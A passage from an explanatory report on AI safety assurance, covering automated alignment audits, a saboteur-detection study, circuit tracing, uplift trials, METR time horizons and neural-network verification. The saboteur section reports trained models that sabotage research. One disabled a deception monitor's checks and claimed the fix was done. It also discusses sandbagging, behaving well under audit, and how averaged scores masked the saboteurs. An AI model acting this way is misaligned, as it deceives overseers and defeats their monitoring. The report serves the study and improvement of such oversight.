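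This is encouraging, especially because Opus 4.1 and the researchers agreed most at the two ends of the scale. Bloom counts a behavior as present when the score is at least 7, so confusing a 4 with a 5 matters little. But 40 transcripts are few, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of the two Claude models that scored best. A developer that switches to a newer judge should repeat the check, and labeling 40 transcripts would take a person ten hours at 15 minutes each.

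Switching the auditor can matter even more. Gupta and colleagues gave a model the trait of growing increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and had several auditors run the same scenarios. The model with the trait scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about six points higher with the other auditors. A developer that changes its auditor and its target at the same time therefore cannot tell which caused a change in the scores.

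Testers also disagree about how strong an auditor should be. Meridian Labs recommends a strong one and blames most disappointing audits on weak ones. The documentation of a competing tool, *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, warns that an auditor that is too strong drives even safe models to the bottom of the scale, which hides the differences between them. Both could be right, because finding any bad behavior at all is a different goal from comparing two models.

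Bloom makes it much faster to replace tests that are no longer useful. Anthropic points out that tests take a long time to develop and can then become useless, either because they end up in the training data of new models or because the models become too capable for them. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors, and say that each test took only a few days to design and generate. Bloom writes new scenarios every time it runs, so it matters less if old ones end up in training data. Gupta and colleagues consider Bloom a poor fit for questions with an objectively right answer, such as whether a piece of code works, because the judge model may not be able to tell if the answer is right.

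### A person and an agent hunt for saboteurs

The most realistic published test of the whole auditing process is *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic uses Claude to write research code and help assess new models, so a model that wanted to undermine the company would have many chances. Anthropic had cited its audits as evidence that its current models were unlikely to do this. The researchers tested whether such an audit would catch a model that did.

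The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code and trained three saboteurs from it. They instructed the model to sabotage Anthropic's work, recorded what it did, removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the records, and trained on what remained. They trained two saboteurs mainly on subtle examples and the third on blatant ones, such as deleting important files. They also included two benign models, the starting model and a version they had trained further on documents about how Claude should behave.

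The auditing agent used about 700 seeds to produce about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model, although the benign models also showed some behavior he would have followed up in a real audit. In one incriminating transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for deception. It made the program's checks return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed.

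The agent's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, the blatant one. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the signal disappeared when it combined thousands of them. If 20 out of 2,100 transcripts score 9 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.07 points, too little to stand out in models that often behave oddly anyway. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

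This weakness looks fixable, since another agent could also read the highest-scoring transcripts. The problem was also worse than normal because all five models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say the scores alone would have exposed every saboteur if the benign models had been as well aligned as the released ones. On the other hand, the saboteurs were easier to catch because they also did some damage in coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

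The most important limit is that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit. A more careful saboteur might do only slightly worse work than it could, in ways that look like honest mistakes. No single transcript would then prove sabotage, so the auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues say that their agents had not yet made such comparisons effectively. A model might also behave well whenever it suspected an audit. The result is therefore good evidence only that Anthropic would catch a saboteur that made no effort to hide.

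### The human part of a real audit

According to Anthropic, Petri had been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 as of May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made Petri a major part of its evaluations of whether models would sabotage AI research. The alignment audits in Anthropic's system cards divide the work between people and agents much as the saboteur test does.

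Automated red-teaming can still require a lot of human work. In August 2025, Anthropic published an assessment of several OpenAI models, for which a Claude-based agent had produced thousands of simulated conversations. Anthropic called this automated testing the most labor-intensive part of the exercise. The researchers assessed the results using both Claude's summaries and their own reading.

Bowman's two hours are the best available measure of how much reading an audit needs, but they are probably close to a minimum. He only had to sort five models into two groups, and did not need to investigate unexplained behavior in the benign ones. In a real audit, someone has to find out what caused such behavior and decide whether it should delay a release. Two hours is still far less than the 175 hours it would take to read all 2,100 transcripts at five minutes each.

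Reading only the worst transcripts also keeps the human work from growing with the number of conversations. A developer could run ten times as many and still have a person read only the 50 that the judge ranked worst. But then nobody will see a serious problem that the judge scored as minor. Anthropic recommends that testers also read a representative sample of transcripts when they explore a new behavior.

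### Do implanted problems resemble natural ones?

The success rates in these experiments come from models in which researchers deliberately implanted problems. Critics can object that these may be easier to find than problems that arise by accident in ordinary training. An implanted behavior usually comes from one narrow source and can be described in a sentence, while a natural one may be vague, appear only in rare situations, or have no name.

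Anthropic acknowledges that its implanted behaviors may be unrepresentative. It argues that researchers need to know the right answer to measure what an auditor misses, and that implanting a behavior provides one. It also points to what the agents found in real models. During the Claude 4 assessment, for example, the third agent came across what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, which nobody had implanted.

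The objection applies to the saboteur test too. The auditing agent got some of the models to admit to their aims, and Treutlein and colleagues accept that this might work only on models trained the way theirs were. They reply that the admissions were probably not essential, because Bowman also found open sabotage by all three saboteurs. That is a fair answer about the admissions, but the researchers had trained the open sabotage into the models as well.

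Discoveries in real models show that automated audits can find natural problems, but not what share of them. Researchers can calculate a share for problems they implant themselves, and larger collections, such as Anthropic's AuditBench with its 56 altered models, make that calculation more precise, but the result still covers only artificial problems. Developers could better estimate the share for natural problems by reviewing past audits. Whenever a released model turns out to have a serious problem, they could check whether the agents in the pre-release audit had recorded any sign of it, whether the judge had scored that record highly, and whether anyone had read it.

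## Which safety work needs people again for every model?

Bowman needed two hours to sort five models, but other human work in assurance takes much longer. People trace a model's internal computations, take part in trials, set the human times that testers compare models with, and decide which dangers to test for. How much of this work a developer can reuse on the next model varies widely.

### Tracing a circuit by hand

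A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out a particular computation. Researchers at Anthropic look for circuits with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another and the answer on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one example, the model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized that answer, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

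The first steps of the method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail, run on compute. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which had 30 million features for Haiku, to stand in for the blocks that process each token. For each prompt they add correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. They also copy the real model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. With all this held fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. Feature *s* contributes to feature *t* the amount

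*A* = *a_s* × *w_st*

where *a_s* is the activation of *s* and *w_st* is the strength of the connection. To use invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature would contribute 2.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program typically removes about 90% of the features and other nodes while losing only 20% of the behavior the graph explains. A person then takes over, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections left.

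The person labels each feature and groups related ones into "supernodes" such as "Texas" or "say a capital". In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote "say Austin". The model also takes a shortcut. Because the graph describes a stand-in for the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the result on the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but "say a capital" hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the real model uses the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

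In March 2025, it took a person a few hours to understand the circuits behind one prompt, even a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues also say that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, each useful result takes an average of 12 hours. A hundred of them would take 1,200 hours and would still cover only short prompts, whereas a model working as an agent can write many thousands of words.

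Building a transcoder takes a lot of resources up front, but researchers can then use it for every prompt they study on the same model. A model trained from scratch needs a new transcoder, and people then have to group its features again. Researchers can reuse the software, the list of prompts and their hypotheses. The hypotheses probably save the most time, because an analyst who expects a two-step route can test for one directly. Some researchers are trying to automate the grouping, although *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* still describes manual analysis as the bottleneck.

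### Trials that measure what people can do

An uplift trial needs people because it measures their performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together simulate how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

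Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, and the trial makes a very large effect unlikely.

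Evidence that is easier to gather would have suggested the opposite. Leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In practice, participants had trouble getting correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

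The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended 37 on average, for a total of about 23,000 hours of their time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial. The paper appeared on February 18, 2026, nearly six months after the last session, so its result describes the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

A second trial could reuse the tasks, the scoring rules and the analysis code. It might also reuse the internet group's results, which don't depend on the new model. That would halve the number of recruits, but the researchers could no longer be sure that the two groups differed only in their access to AI. A second trial would also need larger groups. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did, which left a 36% chance of detecting a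 doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in the first trial.

Trials can also become harder to repeat as people get used to AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, found in early 2025 that experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. AI's effect on developers' speed matters for safety because faster software work could speed up AI research. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, again randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI.

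By February, METR (2026) had concluded that the new data were unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so higher pay might solve part of the problem. The novices in the biology trial were more willing to work without AI, and only four of the 76 in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools.

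### Human times that outlast a model

METR also measures models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length means the time a skilled person takes, so METR needs human baselines, measurements of people doing the same tasks. For HCAST, its main set of tasks, 140 skilled people made 563 attempts, according to *Think Fast* (2026). They worked in the same software environment as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes of four and nine hours give a time of six hours. If nobody succeeds, METR uses the task creator's forecast.

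These baselines are much more reusable than an uplift trial, because the time a person needs for a task doesn't depend on which model is being tested. METR can run a new model on an old task without timing anyone again. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of 228 tasks. Some baselines need repair when a task turns out to be confusing or easy to cheat on. In the same revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, and it gave 26 of the changed tasks new time estimates.

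The bigger problem is that models outgrow the tasks. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 in the previous version to 31 in the January set, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated times. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, METR's David Rein explained that long tasks need people with scarcer expertise, who cost more and fail more often. He put the total cost of the HCAST baselines somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and said that creating the tasks is even harder and more expensive.

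The amount of human work that baselines require therefore depends much more on how fast models improve than on how many are released. Ten minor releases can share one set of baselines. But if horizons double every four months, as Rein tentatively guessed, testers will need tasks eight times as long after a year. If METR wanted three attempts at each of 20 tasks, it would need 480 hours of skilled work at eight hours per attempt, and 3,840 hours at 64 hours per attempt.

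By May 2026, METR was warning that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Analysis choices also matter more when few tasks are hard enough. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, which lowered some horizons by up to 20%.

Measuring a new model takes human work even when all the baselines exist. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks. Then they launch about 1,000 runs, which should take a day but often need restarting because something breaks. Language models and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated to get a high score, and several people review those runs. The whole process takes at least one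 to two weeks. METR says it has limited capacity, and in May its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a result.

Testers can spend less time on setup, but they may then underestimate the model. METR spent roughly one workday per model trying to bring out the full abilities of a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than it spent on some earlier models. It warned that a different setup might have produced much better results.

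### Experts, threat models and safety cases

In fields such as biology and chemistry, developers also have specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Specialists can tell whether convincing instructions would actually work, which an automated judge may not be able to do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that the outside group SecureBio ran automated biology tests and manual red-teaming on one developer's model, and that American and British government bodies tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities.

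Specialists can write down their questions and grading rules so that a developer can run them on later models. But the specialists still have to look for weaknesses that earlier models didn't have, and sometimes they need to design new experiments first. For example, the blogger miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

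Someone also has to decide which dangers to test for. This work, called threat modeling, involves working out how a model could contribute to serious harm, who would be involved, and which steps the model would make easier. Hong and colleagues made such a choice in the biology trial when they left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so the trial did not test whether a novice could complete a whole project.

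The same threat model can be used for many AI models, since it mostly describes the world outside them. People revise it when new evidence makes them doubt one of its assumptions. METR's main concern is that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that the usual reasons for thinking them safe no longer hold. Rein told AXRP that a time horizon of about 40 hours would make METR a lot more concerned, but that he had become less confident in this rule of thumb after METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down.

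Finally, the results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Developers can reuse much of the text for the next model, as in Anthropic's "delta" approach. People probably have the most new work to do when the old argument depended on the model lacking an ability that the new model has. For example, if a developer had argued that its model could not do AI research on its own, and the next model can, people need a different argument, perhaps that monitoring would catch any misbehavior. That argument needs its own evidence. Rein says METR has started working on better measures of how well people can monitor models, partly for this reason.

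Few organizations publish the staff hours behind such arguments. The closest published example from outside a developer is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. The assessment window lasted four weeks, and any model a company built afterwards would need at least a partial reassessment.

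### How long developers allow for testing

The calendar time spent on safety testing is easier to find than the staff hours. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

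The people who spoke to the newspaper said the tests had become less thorough. The shorter testing period alone would not prove this, because automation could let a developer do the same work faster. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR said it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software around the model. METR expected that more effort would have brought out higher performance.

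Other developers have given outside testers weeks. Google DeepMind gave them "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, according to miclchen. The Future of Life Institute lists one developer's testers, whose longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. The six weeks between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would just fit a four-week evaluation, but not an eight-week laboratory trial.

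### Scarce people and slow events

Some of this work is slow only because few people can do it. In circuit analysis, for example, analysts can study different prompts at the same time, so the 1,200 hours for a hundred useful results would take one person about 30 working weeks, or 30 people about one week. Expert red-teaming can also be split among people, although few know enough about dangerous pathogens to do it. Threat models and safety cases are harder to split up, because someone has to understand the whole argument.

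Other work is slow because some steps can't be sped up. In the biology trial, participants had to keep cells alive through three rounds of growth and waited up to a day for each set of DNA sequencing results. More staff could not have made the cells divide faster. More laboratory space would have let the researchers run more participants at once, making the result more precise but no quicker. For human baselines, many people can work on different tasks in parallel, but a 64-hour task still takes one person at least eight working days.

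Even in the biology trial, the slow laboratory sessions account for only a minority of the delay. They lasted 57 days, and the paper came out 180 days after they ended. Researchers spent at least part of those 180 days analyzing results, writing, and consulting an advisory board about whether publication was safe. More people or better tools might speed up all of that work.

A developer can also start the slow events earlier. If it gave participants a snapshot of the model eight weeks before the planned release, the laboratory work could finish on time. But the result would apply to the snapshot, and someone would have to judge whether later training had changed the model enough to matter.

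## Can formal verification keep up as neural networks grow?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that no tester would think of trying. It needs no human participants or cell cultures, and a developer can run the same software on each new model, so in principle it can scale with compute instead of human labor. However, the computation required can grow far faster than the network.

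The property is usually local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the answer. Suppose a network correctly labels a photo of a stop sign. The software has to prove that "stop" would still get the highest score if every pixel value changed by up to *ε*:

*f*_stop(**x**) > *f_j*(**x**) for every other label *j* and every **x** with |*xᵢ* − *pᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for all *i*

Here **p** is the photo, *i* runs over its pixel values, and *f_j*(**x**) is the network's score for label *j*. A typical *ε* is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Even a 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values, and more than 10^1465 images lie within one step of it, too many to test one by one.

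### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks use ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The invented network below has four ReLUs, and its input *x* can be anything from −1 to 1.

| Value | Formula | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | max(0, *x*) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| *b* | max(0, −*x*) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| *c* | max(0, *a* + *b*) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
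| *d* | max(0, *a* − *b*) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Output *y* | *c* − *d* | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |

Interval bounds are the simplest way to verify a network. The software works forward through the layers and records the lowest and highest value each unit could take. The bounds are exact in the first layer but too wide in the second, because the software ignores that *a* and *b* depend on the same *x*. It adds their highest values and gets an upper bound of 2 for *c*. But *a* reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and *b* only when *x* is −1, so *c* never exceeds 1. This error makes the calculated output range three times as wide as the true one.

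Suppose an output above 1.5 would be dangerous. This network is safe, but interval bounds cannot prove it. They never certify an unsafe network, but they often fail to certify a safe one, especially a deep one, because the ranges can widen at every layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such methods can make stupid mistakes because they overestimate so much, but work well in practice.

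### Why exact answers can take so long

Software can get an exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. In each case it assumes a given ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its highest output. In the small network, splitting at *x* = 0 is enough. Interval bounds then give an output of 0 to 1 for negative *x* and −1 to 1 for positive *x*, so the output never exceeds 1.5.

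Simple bounds often show that a ReLU is always on or always off for the inputs in question. Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases to check, so 30 give about a billion. At a millisecond per case, checking them all would take about 12 days, and with 40 undecided ReLUs it would take about 35 years.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Here a solution would be an input that breaks the property, which can be checked by running the network once. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, so a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for thousands of scheduling and logic problems that nobody has found a way to solve quickly.

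Verifying a neural network can be as hard as solving a logic problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems from an annual competition for verification software. For some of them, the designer turned random logical formulas into ReLU networks. Each network can give a certain output only if some choice of true and false values makes its formula true, so verifying the network also solves the logic problem.

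Four of the competing tools nevertheless solved all 100 of these problems. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the networks developers train in practice may be easier to verify. When a network is safe by a wide margin, software may be able to prove the property using only rough bounds.

Katz and colleagues demonstrated this on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which could in theory mean checking about 10^90 cases. Their software left ReLUs undecided for as long as possible and could ignore many of them. It proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in this set with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

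### Tighter bounds and fewer cases

Much of the progress came from linear bound propagation, which describes each unit by straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. If the input *z* of a ReLU lies between *l* and *u*, where *l* is negative and *u* is positive, then:

*αz* ≤ max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

The slope *α* can be anything from 0 to 1. In the small network, the upper lines are *a* ≤ (1 + *x*)/2 and *b* ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. When the software adds them, *x* cancels, leaving *a* + *b* ≤ 1. So *c* is at most 1, *d* is at least 0, and the output is at most 1, which proves the network safe without splitting it into cases.

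The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, starts with linear bounds and adjusts their slopes step by step to make the bounds as tight as possible. If that doesn't settle the question, it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem in two, and calculates new bounds for each half. It discards any half it proves safe and keeps splitting the rest. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, still takes exponential time in the worst case, but good bounds can eliminate an enormous number of cases at once.

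### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the internals altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the best-known version in 2019. The software adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is more than one half, no change to the input smaller than the radius *R* can alter the result:

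*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The formula works because a small change to the input only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the probabilities cannot change much. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small image, is about 3/255 per value.

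The software has to estimate *p*. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each input to be 99.9% confident. The compute needed therefore grows only in proportion to the compute used to run the network, which makes this the most scalable of the methods. For a 1,000-token prompt to a language model, 100,000 runs would process 100 million tokens and cost about $300 at $3 per million. Certifying 1,000 prompts would cost $300,000, which a large developer could afford.

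The guarantee would be less useful to the developer. It applies to the vote over noisy copies, so users would have to receive the result of such a vote instead of a single answer from the model. Words also can't be changed by a numerical amount such as 0.64, so versions for text delete or replace words at random. Their guarantee covers only a limited number of changed words, but someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt.

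### How large the networks are

The competition provides the best evidence of what exact methods can handle. Each tool runs on a rented cloud computer with at most one GPU. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on four of the 24 problem sets.

| Networks | Weights | Time limit per problem | Solved |
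|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the largest vision transformer, yet the software solved every VGG-16 problem. In some of those problems, only one pixel can change, which probably leaves few ReLUs undecided. The transformer problems are harder partly because their designers removed the ones that simple bounds could solve. Transformers are also inherently harder to verify, because they multiply activations together and use functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

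The competition's transformers are the most relevant comparison for leading language models, which are also transformers. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. They sort small images into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Gemma Scope 2, has about 350,000 times as many weights. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 method aimed at large GPT models, but none of the networks they describe generates text.

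One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties, while no other tool reported more than 123. This could be a breakthrough or a bug. The designers had excluded problems with a known counterexample, so a false claim of proof would probably not be caught. The organizers also penalized ten of ACT's answers elsewhere in the track for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, so its transformer result needs independent confirmation.

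Another set of problems gives some evidence of how network size affects verification. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, 6.6% of the runs timed out on the standard network and 14.3% on a wider one. For changes of up to 8/255, width made almost no difference, and 1.3% of the runs timed out on either network.

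Training a network this way makes it less accurate. At 8/255, the standard network labeled only 57% of images correctly, and Kaulen could certify just 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of the same images correctly. Developers of commercial language models are unlikely to accept such a large loss of accuracy.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Most verification software doesn't use any information about how a particular network does its job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such information could make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models get 99.92% of the roughly 17 million possible inputs right.

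The researchers first worked out how one of the models finds the largest number. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so most of its attention goes to the largest. It then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Measurements on the other 150 models showed that they work in the same way.

A proof here is a program that reads a model's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy that the model is certain to reach. The researchers created 102 proofs that use the explanation to different degrees. The simplest runs the model on every input. The "cubic" proof considers only inputs with at most three different numbers and uses a mathematical argument to cover the rest. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the model with simpler approximations.

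| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column measures how much of the model's behavior the proof must treat as unknown. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting computation by another factor of 16 loses much more accuracy, lowering the guarantee to 70%. The guarantee also depends on skill in constructing the proof. Without one trick for bounding errors, the sub-cubic proof takes about the same amount of computation but guarantees only 35%.

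The guarantee weakens because the explanation is slightly wrong. Every model contains small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all push the model away from the right answer. Suppose 10,000 of these irregularities each introduce an error that shifts a score by up to 1. If the errors are independent, they will mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 100, but a proof has to allow for a shift of 10,000. Gross and colleagues describe the compounding of these errors as a key challenge, and it would probably be much worse in a model with dozens of layers. One response is to accept heuristic explanations that fall short of proof.

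The most encouraging result for assurance is that the proofs carried over from one model to another. People wrote the mathematical argument once, for any weights in a model of this design, and a computer then calculated the guarantee for each of the 151 models. The method also worked on 604 more models trained on inputs of various lengths. But all these models had the same simple design and had learned nearly the same task. A new language model that does something in an unfamiliar way would get a weak guarantee until somebody explained how it does it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to test explanations, since a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

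### Writing down what "safe" means

Even unlimited computation would not determine which properties to prove. Aviation engineers could write ten properties for ACAS Xu because aircraft positions and speeds are numbers, and the engineers know which combinations are dangerous. Four of the ten apply to all 45 networks, and engineers could recheck them on a new version without writing new properties. Power companies similarly have fixed limits on how much current a line can carry.

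Nobody can yet write "harmless" as a formula. Whether an answer about medication does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and people disagree about many cases. A developer could train a second network to recognize harmful answers, then prove that the model never produces an answer this network rejects. But the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the second network fails to recognize.

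A set of language problems in the competition shows how much of even a simple goal can be lost when it is turned into something software can prove. The designers wanted a classifier to recognize when a user asks a medical question or asks whether a chatbot is human, however the user words the question. They took example sentences and made variations by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase them. Another language model turned each variation into 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained all the variations of a sentence. The software had to prove that a small classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

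The two best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no real sentence, and a user may word the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proofs also do not check the language model that produces the numbers, which is much larger than the 4,000-weight classifier. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen inputs to larger systems, but even this modest use depends on people choosing good examples and variations.

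So writing specifications takes skilled labor, but not necessarily for every model. As with a threat model, a developer can reuse a specification until a new model can do something the specification doesn't cover.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Clark Barrett (who also worked on Reluplex) and others, proposes making proof central to AI safety. It argues that once an AI system is dangerous enough, its developer should have to show that it is safe, as in other safety-critical industries. The guarantee would have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper claims that such systems could plausibly be built and remain competitive with systems that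 have no guarantee.

Critics mostly doubt that the world model can be accurate enough. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most involve physical and biological processes that nobody can model precisely enough for a proof. For example, researchers would need a reliable mathematical model of the human body to prove that an AI-designed molecule will harm no one. A proof based on a bad model would be valid, but researchers would learn little from it about what happens to patients.

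Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be complete. It can overestimate the danger where knowledge is lacking, and it can give probabilities instead of certainties. That works well if the system can be cautious and remain useful. An automated power grid can keep a margin below its limits and still deliver power. But a chatbot that refused whenever its developer could not rule out harm would refuse most requests, so such caution conflicts with the claim that guaranteed systems would remain competitive.

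A better reply is to verify ordinary programs instead of neural networks. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another coauthor of the proposal, says people should stop assuming that they have to deploy powerful neural networks directly. An AI system could instead write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Programs are much easier to verify than millions of trained weights because each part of a program usually has a clear purpose. Tegmark says his group is helping to verify the messaging app Signal.

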